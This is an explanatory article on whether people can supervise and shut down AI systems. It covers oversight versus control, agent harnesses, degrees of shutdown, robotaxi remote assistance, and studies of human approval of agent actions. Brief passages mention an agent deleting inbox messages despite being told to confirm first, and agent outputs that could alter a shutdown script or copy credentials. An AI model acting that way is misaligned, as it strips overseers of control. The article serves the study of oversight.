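# What "unsupervised" means for AI systems, and whether people can keep the ability to shut them down

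## What it means for an AI system to be supervised or shut down

An AI system is supervised if people can know what it does and can change or stop what it is doing. Shutting it down can mean anything from halting a single task to cutting the power to the computers that run it. Supervision and shutdown have become practical concerns as companies give AI systems work that people used to do step by step, such as writing software or handling payments. A system may now take many actions before a person looks at any of them. Whoever is responsible for such a system needs to know whether people can notice and correct what it does wrong, and whether they can make it stop.

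Supervising an AI system does not guarantee the ability to shut it down, or vice versa. The operator of a data center can cut the power to a model even if nobody there reads its outputs. A developer may know a model very well but cannot stop the copies other people run once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published.

"Unsupervised" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, where unsupervised learning is training on data that isn't labeled with the right answers. The term describes how a system learned and doesn't indicate whether anyone supervises it while it operates.

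### Three ways a running system can be unsupervised

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, of the Soviet Air Defence Forces, had to alert the Soviet leadership if the warning data pointed to a nuclear attack. When the alarms came, he judged them to be a malfunction. Leins and Kaspersen (2021), in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, retell the case because Petrov had what many people who watch automated systems lack. He was at his post, he knew enough about the limits of the machine's analysis to doubt it, and he had 30 minutes to decide. If the person watching a system lacks any one of these conditions, the system is in effect unsupervised.

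In the simplest case, an AI system is unsupervised when nobody watches it and nobody has to approve what it does. This can be deliberate. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a review of what supervision requires, notes that developers of open-weight chatbots generally have no oversight of them once other people deploy them, and accepts that some uses, such as a text adventure game, arguably need none. Supervision can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The review describes a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. The design assumes that somebody will notice the stopped car, which may no longer be true once the company uses the car for deliveries with no one inside.

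A system can also be unsupervised while someone watches it, if the observer cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex piece of software. Automated tests can check the result, but watching the changes as they happen achieves little, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a given change will affect. People also get bored or distracted when they have to watch a largely autonomous machine for long periods, according to research cited by Leins and Kaspersen.

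Finally, people may see the problem and understand it correctly but respond too slowly. According to Manheim and Homewood, human intervention fails when harm happens before a person can understand the situation and react. Network delay adds to the response time if the person works remotely. Leins and Kaspersen contrast Petrov's half hour with the milliseconds in which automated systems now make decisions.

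A system can act too fast for anyone to step in and still be supervised. A car's fuel injection is one example. Nobody needs to step in, because engineers can specify in advance the situations it will meet and build in limits for them. This works for narrow machines, but an AI system with an open-ended task may meet situations that nobody has listed. Manheim and Homewood argue that people cannot design adequate limits with present methods when the context changes or the scope of action is open.

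These problems have different remedies, so choosing one depends on finding out which problem a given system has. Hiring someone to watch helps only if nobody was watching. An observer who cannot judge the system's actions needs better tools or more expertise, and more time may not help. An observer who understands the actions but reacts too slowly needs a system that waits for approval, or limits that take effect without human action.

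### Oversight, control and the loop

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" without clearly defining it. The confusion is older than AI. In work on company boards that Manheim and Homewood draw on, Cullen and Brennan found that some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. Manheim and Homewood separate them as follows.

Supervision includes both control and oversight. Control consists of limits or interventions that people set beforehand or apply in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight consists of monitoring, reviewing and correcting a system, often after it has acted, to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. It includes the work of managers and regulators who never touch the system.

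A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment that is under way, and oversight when it discovers the fraud the next day and reverses the payment. Oversight may be good enough in this case, because the money comes back. Hospital infusion pumps have preset dose ranges because nobody can reverse a fatal dose.

Timing does not always distinguish oversight from control. In red-teaming, testers attack a system before its release to find its faults. Manheim and Homewood count this as oversight even though it comes first, because finding a fault does not remove it and somebody still has to add a control. Similarly, an automated monitor that raises an alarm at unusual behavior prevents nothing unless the person who receives the alarm can block the action. Oversight prevents harm only where it leads to control. A company with excellent logs but no way to interrupt its system has oversight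 without control. Shutdown procedures are a form of control, but they depend on oversight because somebody has to recognize when a shutdown is needed.

How supervision is described also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One manager may describe the line as a machine under outside oversight, while another may describe the machine and inspector as a single system with control built in. Both descriptions are legitimate, but whoever documents the supervision should state which one applies.

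A second set of terms describes the person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human after the loop reviews what the system has already done. People are out of the loop when they have no involvement at all. Approving and intervening are forms of control, while watching is a form of oversight.

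A person can fit one of these labels without being able to supervise the system. "On the loop" can describe both a test driver with both hands near the wheel and a remote worker who looks after a fleet of driverless taxis. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems that include a person only as a formality, with no way for that person to decide differently. Leins and Kaspersen are more critical of the terms themselves. They write that "in the loop" in engineering required a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers then adopted "on the loop" to move people further away. They doubt that any single person can understand all the sensors, data and software of a complex system, let alone intervene meaningfully.

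Manheim and Homewood take a more moderate view. They hold that a human in the loop can provide effective control if the designers have planned for it and can give a substantive argument that it works. Petrov's case suggests that they are right. But on their view, anyone who claims that a system is supervised has to prove it, and showing that a person is present is not enough.

### The model and the program around it

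Many of the AI systems that now raise these questions are agents. An agent is an AI model connected to an ordinary program, often called a harness. The model only takes in and produces text or other data, and the harness carries out the model's outputs as actions.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The program sends the model a description of the task and a list of the available actions. The model outputs text containing a request to pay a supplier. The program recognizes the request, uses a credential (a password or digital key) to send the payment through the bank, adds the bank's confirmation to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output contains no request or the program reaches a limit. The model has no contact with the bank except through the program.

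An operator can therefore try to stop an agent in two ways. The first is to add a message to the text that the model receives, in which case the model's next output determines what happens. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing agents, inserts a shutdown request into a task under way, gives the agent a means of verifying the request, and records whether the agent halts or continues. The second way is to end the program. What the model would have produced then makes no difference, because a refusal to stop is text, which has no effect unless a program carries it out.

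Ending the program does not undo what it has already done. If it let the model run code with wide permissions, earlier outputs may have started a second program that keeps running, copied a credential to another machine, or altered the script that the operator meant to use for the shutdown. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar point in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). He defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt an agent's action, and says that whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power. But if someone used AI to spread a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy, device by device.

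A statement about a model's willingness to stop is incomplete without a description of the program that uses the model and that program's permissions. Safeguards can also depend on more than the model. Manheim and Homewood observe that a model may avoid unacceptable outputs only because of the instructions a particular product gives it. If a customer reaches the same model another way, with different instructions, the system may lack that safeguard.

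### Degrees of shutdown

People use "kill switch" to mean very different things, which causes some of their disagreements about whether one is possible. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but thinks a global one is almost impossible. In the same article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. They are describing different degrees of shutdown. The main ones appear below, roughly from mildest to most drastic. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce outputs.

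| Degree | What happens | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt one task | The program stops calling the model for that task | Other tasks, and anything the agent has already started |
| Throttle | The operator slows the model or gives it less computing power | All of its work, at a lower rate |
| Restrict a capability | The agent loses one ability, such as running code | The rest of its work |
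| Revoke access | Services reject the agent's credentials, or the developer suspends a user | The model itself, and service to other users |
| Stop inference | The operator's copies of the model produce no more outputs | Ordinary programs that the agent set running |
| Cut power | The computers at that site stop | Copies and programs on other machines |
| Delete the weights | The operator can no longer restart the model from its own files | Copies that other people hold |

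Several of these degrees appear in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. It would also direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider milder measures, such as throttling and moving operations that depend on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. The bill is not law. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, was still seeking its passage in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

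The bill's list does not include deletion. A company under an emergency order would instead have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, finds no such requirement in the other proposals it examines. There is a good case for the requirement. If the order was a mistake, the operator can restart the system after any other degree of shutdown, but deletion may be permanent. Deletion also destroys evidence that investigators need, and it does not remove copies outside the operator's control.

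A more drastic shutdown is not always safer. The EU's AI Act refers to a stop button or similar procedure that halts a system "in a safe state", meaning that neither the system nor whatever it was running does further harm. *The Law of Stop* points out that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on which of the several layers between the program and the power supply the stop acted on, and on what the operator preserved at each step. For example, an agent that loses power halfway through moving patient records between databases may leave some records in neither. Halting the task at the next convenient point would take longer but do less damage.

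### Early statements by Turing and Wiener

The idea of switching off a thinking machine is nearly as old as the digital computer. Alan Turing mentioned it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge. He said that if machines came to think more intelligently than people, the human species would "feel greatly humbled", even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not propose this as a safety measure or discuss whether it would work. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how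 it did so, which makes human criticism too late to matter. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot feel the position of the body and so falls as surely as someone with paralysis. When a machine works faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

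## Judging whether a system is really supervised

Wiener feared that people would learn too late that they should have switched a machine off. Whoever is responsible for a system can test beforehand what its overseers can see and do, to find out whether they would learn in time.

The EU's AI Act contains one list of things to test. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. As far as the circumstances call for it, providers must enable overseers to:

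- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, for example with a stop button

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a loose collection of items, some concrete and others vague. The paper starts instead from what a person needs to reduce a risk. The person must have an action available that averts the risk (causal power) and must know that the risk is near and which action would help (epistemic access). They must also be able to choose that action and carry it through, which someone drowsy or distracted may fail to do (self-control), and they must want to do so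 (fitting intentions).

Neither list makes time a separate condition, although Manheim and Homewood count a mismatch of speed among the most critical ways supervision fails. Combining the three sources gives five conditions. The table lists attention under the first condition and motives under the third.

| The overseer... | Evidence that this is so | Nominal version |
|---|---|---|
| sees the relevant facts | Overseers notice faults that testers have planted, late in a shift as well as early | A screen that shows only the problems the system reports about itself |
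| understands them | In cases with a known answer, overseers tell faulty actions from sound ones | Training that covers the controls but not the system's typical errors |
| has authority to act | Past cases in which someone stopped the system and suffered no penalty | A right to override that nobody uses, because each use requires a written defense |
| has a means that works | Drills in which the stop takes effect on the live system | A stop button that nobody has tried since the last update |
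| has enough time | Response times under heavy load, compared with the time to harm | An average response time from a quiet week |

An overseer often cannot detect a failure from the output alone. A recruiter who sees an AI system's ranking of applicants, but not the applications, cannot tell whether the ranking is fair. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 calls for overseers to understand the output but does not mention the input. Even if the recruiter has both, seeing the ranking first can sway the recruiter's judgment. One remedy Sterz and colleagues mention is to show overseers the output only after they have made up their own minds.

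People find it harder to keep watching a reliable system. When it has worked well for months, they reasonably turn to other tasks, and if nothing bad follows they may stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. A record with few interventions can therefore mean either that the system made few mistakes or that the overseers missed them. Testers can distinguish the two by planting faults and seeing whether the overseers catch them.

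Overseers need to understand a system well enough to recognize the risk and pick an action that reduces it, but they don't need to understand it completely. How much they need to know depends on the system. Manheim and Homewood generally expect them to know its inputs and outputs, its components and how these interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change.

Incentives can keep overseers from using their formal authority. A personnel manager may have to guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the remedy for unfairness is to invite people with lower scores. Sterz and colleagues also warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

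The same authors use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. They do not count a control as a pseudo-option just because using it is unattractive, for example because it halts a whole production line. That is right about whether people have the means to stop the system, but when stopping it is expensive, they may still lack the authority in practice. Employees won't press a working stop button if they would be fired for a false alarm.

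### The time condition

The last condition can be written as an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm

The time it takes to stop a failure should be measured from when the failure begins. Suppose a monitor checks an invoice-paying agent's payments every ten minutes, a clerk needs five minutes to read an alert and decide, and the bank needs one minute to cancel a payment. Up to 16 minutes can pass between the mistake and the cancellation. If transfers become final within seconds, the clerk is always too late. If the company holds every payment for an hour, the supervision becomes effective because the same clerk can cancel the payment in time.

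The right-hand side of the inequality is the time until harm becomes *irreversible*, so people have plenty of time to catch a mistake they can easily undo. When harm is immediate and permanent, monitoring cannot satisfy the inequality, and only preset limits or prior approval will work.

The terms on the left have to be worst-case values. An overseer who usually answers in ten seconds may take ten minutes when many alerts arrive together, and all the time an alert waits in the queue counts. If the network fails, the stop may never take effect.

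### Putting the claim on record

Manheim and Homewood ask for a written record of each method of supervision, covering which risk it addresses, when it operates, what the human does, which assumptions it depends on, how it can fail, and when someone will review it. As a simple measure of supervision, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If overseers look at half of a system's actions, notice 80 percent of the failures among them and repair 90 percent of those, they repair only 36 percent of all failures (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), assuming failures are equally common in the half they skip.

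Manheim and Homewood also grade teams on a five-level scale. At level 1, a team has controls but has not defined the risks, and they regard its controls as false assurance. At level 2, the team publicizes its methods but leaves key risks unaddressed. At level 3, it describes its risks and methods publicly and correctly but has no process that monitors everything important. At level 4, it also weighs trade-offs and documents its mitigations, but only for some phases of development or without continuous monitoring. At level 5, it covers all the appropriate risks, starting before the system's first internal use, and prepares for risks nobody has identified yet.

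### Driverless taxis

Tesla uses "Supervised" and "Unsupervised" as product labels. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* explains to owners that a car with this software can drive itself almost anywhere, but that the driver must watch and remains responsible for speed and control at all times. Pressing the brake or steering by hand ends the automated driving, so the driver has full authority and a way to take over immediately. The weak points are time and attention. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who takes two seconds to notice a mistake and brake has already covered more than 60 meters. The car is supervised only while the driver pays attention, and the better the software drives, the more tempting it is to look away.

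In an "Unsupervised" car, nobody on board has that duty. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla's Robotaxi service ran in only six American metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones, and that every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the second quarter of 2027, at first only for cars that join the Robotaxi fleet. Some of the taxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026), so a passenger who saw a mistake coming could not steer the car.

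People still help these cars remotely. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, answered that a truck should stay safe even if nobody responds to its request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gave a similar assurance.

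According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its remote agents work in a pool and respond when a car's software sends a question, such as how to get around an obstacle. They do not watch the cars. An agent answers or suggests a path, and the software may reject the advice. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most questions before one arrives. Agents cannot steer, except that specialists have a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

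Tesla's staff can do more. They too work from a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, but according to Tesla's letter they may change a car's path, reboot its systems or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort they may drive it, though they can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and cannot then go faster than 10. The same letter describes the Austin service as fully autonomous since June 2025. Outsiders have had trouble confirming such claims. As late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the fleet appeared to be fully autonomous.

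At both companies, a remote worker learns of a problem only if the car or a passenger reports it. The worker's answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information that its software did not reject. The report also emphasizes transmission delays of about 100 to 500 milliseconds, but its evidence that they are dangerous concerns driving by remote control. When remote workers only give advice, the seconds they need to think and the wait for a free worker matter more than transmission delays.

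That wait depends partly on staffing. The latest published figures, in Waymo's *Advice, not control*, are about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on February 17, 2026, or roughly one for every 43. The ratio may have changed since, as Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week across all its cities in February and about 357,000 a week in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla has given Markey no staff numbers, and none of the seven companies would tell him how often their staff intervene.

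The ratio of agents to cars means little without knowing how often cars need help. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. One agent for every 43 cars would then be ample if the average car needed help once an hour, but if every car needed help four times an hour, the queue would grow until demand fell.

Something like this happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion, though Waymo's account does not give their number or how long they waited. The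 power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this put the connection to the remote staff at risk. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult when remote assistance treats each car separately.

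Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That description fits, because each request was routine but the design let one event trigger a great many at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that remote assistance needs regulation. Markey has since asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

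Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing human checks. The change is sensible if agents almost always confirmed what the software already planned to do, but Waymo has not published how often agents changed the software's plan.

By the five conditions, a moving driverless taxi has no human supervisor. Nobody sees a mistake unless the car reports it, and a collision would happen before any advice arrived. A stopped car that has sent a request for help does have a supervisor, as long as the network works and few other cars are sending requests. The fleet as a whole is supervised, because managers in San Francisco recognized the problem and had a command that worked, although they issued it after the cars had added to the gridlock.

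This verdict does not mean the taxis are unsafe. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Its safety case relies mainly on limits built into the software and on reviews of incidents afterward, with remote agents in a minor role. Those limits have gaps, however. In August, when Waymo was in 15 American cities, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle. Outsiders also cannot fully check the arrangements for remote help. An independent firm audited the program in 2025, but Waymo keeps its staffing ratios and fallback procedures confidential, while the upper levels of Manheim and Homewood's scale require public documentation.

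### Overseers who are there to take the blame

Some critics suspect that companies and lawmakers put a human beside a machine mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Tesla's rule that the driver is responsible at all times is open to this criticism, because it applies whether or not the driver could have noticed a mistake in time.

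The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share the worry. In a passage that Manheim and Homewood quote, they write that "humans aren't a regulatory or design patch" for problems in the structure of a whole system. They argue that lawmakers and designers must first specify what the human is there to do, not that the human should be removed. The job may be to correct errors, to stop the system in an emergency, to give affected people a reason for a decision, or to carry liability. Each job needs different powers and training. A remote agent whose job is to free stopped cars needs a good view of the scene and a short queue. It would make no sense to blame that agent for a collision at full speed.

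Sterz and colleagues' analysis supports this reply. They argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, three of the four things that make an overseer effective. An overseer who could not have known about a failure or prevented it is therefore not morally responsible for it, though the law may assign liability differently. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

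Sterz and colleagues still expect accountability to help, because people who must explain their conduct will pay closer attention, even if some also become afraid to override the system. In the school bus case, answering the car's questions was the remote agent's job. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on whether the video showed the extended stop sign and whether the training had covered American school buses.

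## How well people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

Step-by-step approval, the standard way to supervise a software agent, resembles the work of a robotaxi company's remote staff, who answer questions that the cars send them. Before the agent runs a command, changes a file or sends a message, the program around the model pauses and shows the user a prompt, and the action happens only if the user allows it. This easily meets three of the five conditions for supervision: users have the authority to refuse, a refusal stops the action, and the program waits as long as they need. It is less certain that users look closely enough to see a dangerous action, or know enough to recognize one.

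The program that runs an agent has to enforce the pause for approval, because the model may not follow an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

### Anthropic's experiment

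Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) takes over most approvals. The classifier decides before an action runs, unlike AI monitors that alert staff afterward. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in support of the change.

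Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behavior mattered. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

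The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so combining the two would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

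The testers had less reason to be careful than people whose own files are at stake, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether people pay more attention after a scare. It also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

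Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Fewer interruptions make its product more useful, and in the same announcement it tells customers that auto mode users complete about 25 percent more code changes and can leave the agent running for hours. Its evidence from real use is also weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and an AI model graded the harm.

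Outside evidence supports the finding about people better than the finding about the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that an earlier version of the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it evaluated and raised false alarms on 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The 89 percent figure is therefore best read as a rate for obvious dangers.

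### Experiments outside Anthropic

People can do much better than 13.6 percent. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. They also refused about 6 percent of the actions the task required.

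Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope, so they had frequent reasons to refuse. They also faced a different kind of judgment, since some of the overreach was arguably welcome. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 let it read private messages.

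In a second group, an AI model allowed 8 of the actions by itself and referred the other 10 to the participant. It referred all 7 cases of overreach, but participants then approved 46 percent of them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. Yan worked alone, and the participants had no real money or data at risk. Still, the second group shows that detecting every case of overreach gives limited protection if a person can then approve the actions.

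People may also miss problems without realizing it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty work. Participants readily found the fault when an automatic check visibly failed, but they often missed it and remained confident when the faulty work passed the checks. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the supervision works.

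### What users do in practice

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But by June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier to check commands, these users would probably have run them with no review.

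Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 usage study, found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

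Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they supervise, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but few of their interruptions seem to concern danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). People who are only watching may also step in too late, because a command can delete a folder before they finish reading it.

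Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the share was still 61 percent. Reviewing the finished code does not replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

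Developers who knew about the risks tended to review actions less closely. Of those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Companies should not expect warnings to make their staff much more careful.

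### Why attention fails

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists knew most of the reasons people miss dangerous actions. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

Requiring users to respond to each approval prompt doesn't ensure that they pay attention to it. Bainbridge noted the same problem in factories that made operators log readings to keep them attentive: "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking "approve" is even easier than copying a number. The industry calls approving prompts by habit "approval fatigue".

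Her deeper objection is that companies automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better, then ask a person to check the computer. If the person's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the computer's. Operators also lose their skills when they stop doing the work, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but these problems remained.

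Automation bias is a further difficulty, because it affects even people who are paying attention. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but still fell from 82 to 46 percent. The effect varies between settings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on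 AI advice.

Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out information that even an attentive expert would need to decide correctly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

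In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Work pressure also affects what people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving actions because they are tired or need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. Someone with a deadline has a strong incentive to approve, since refusing delays the work immediately, while approving is unlikely to cause harm on any given day.

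### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments have nevertheless made human review a condition for using algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

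Green criticizes all of these approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve every decision. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release people, which increased detention. None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" input. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to low-level staff.

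Green's evidence mainly concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Refusing a command that erases a database should be easier than judging a prediction like that. His evidence also includes an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his remedy applies to agents with little change. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it as planned. For AI agents, tests of that oversight can plant fake dangerous prompts like those in Anthropic's experiment.

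### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 approval prompts a day, 10 of them for dangerous actions. At the testers' average rate, the staff would miss about 8.6 of the 10. At its rate in the same experiment, the classifier would miss about 1.1. If each employee answers 200 prompts in one long session, three quarters of the prompts come after the first 50. People catch only 5 percent of dangerous actions in these late prompts, so they would miss 9.5 of every 10.

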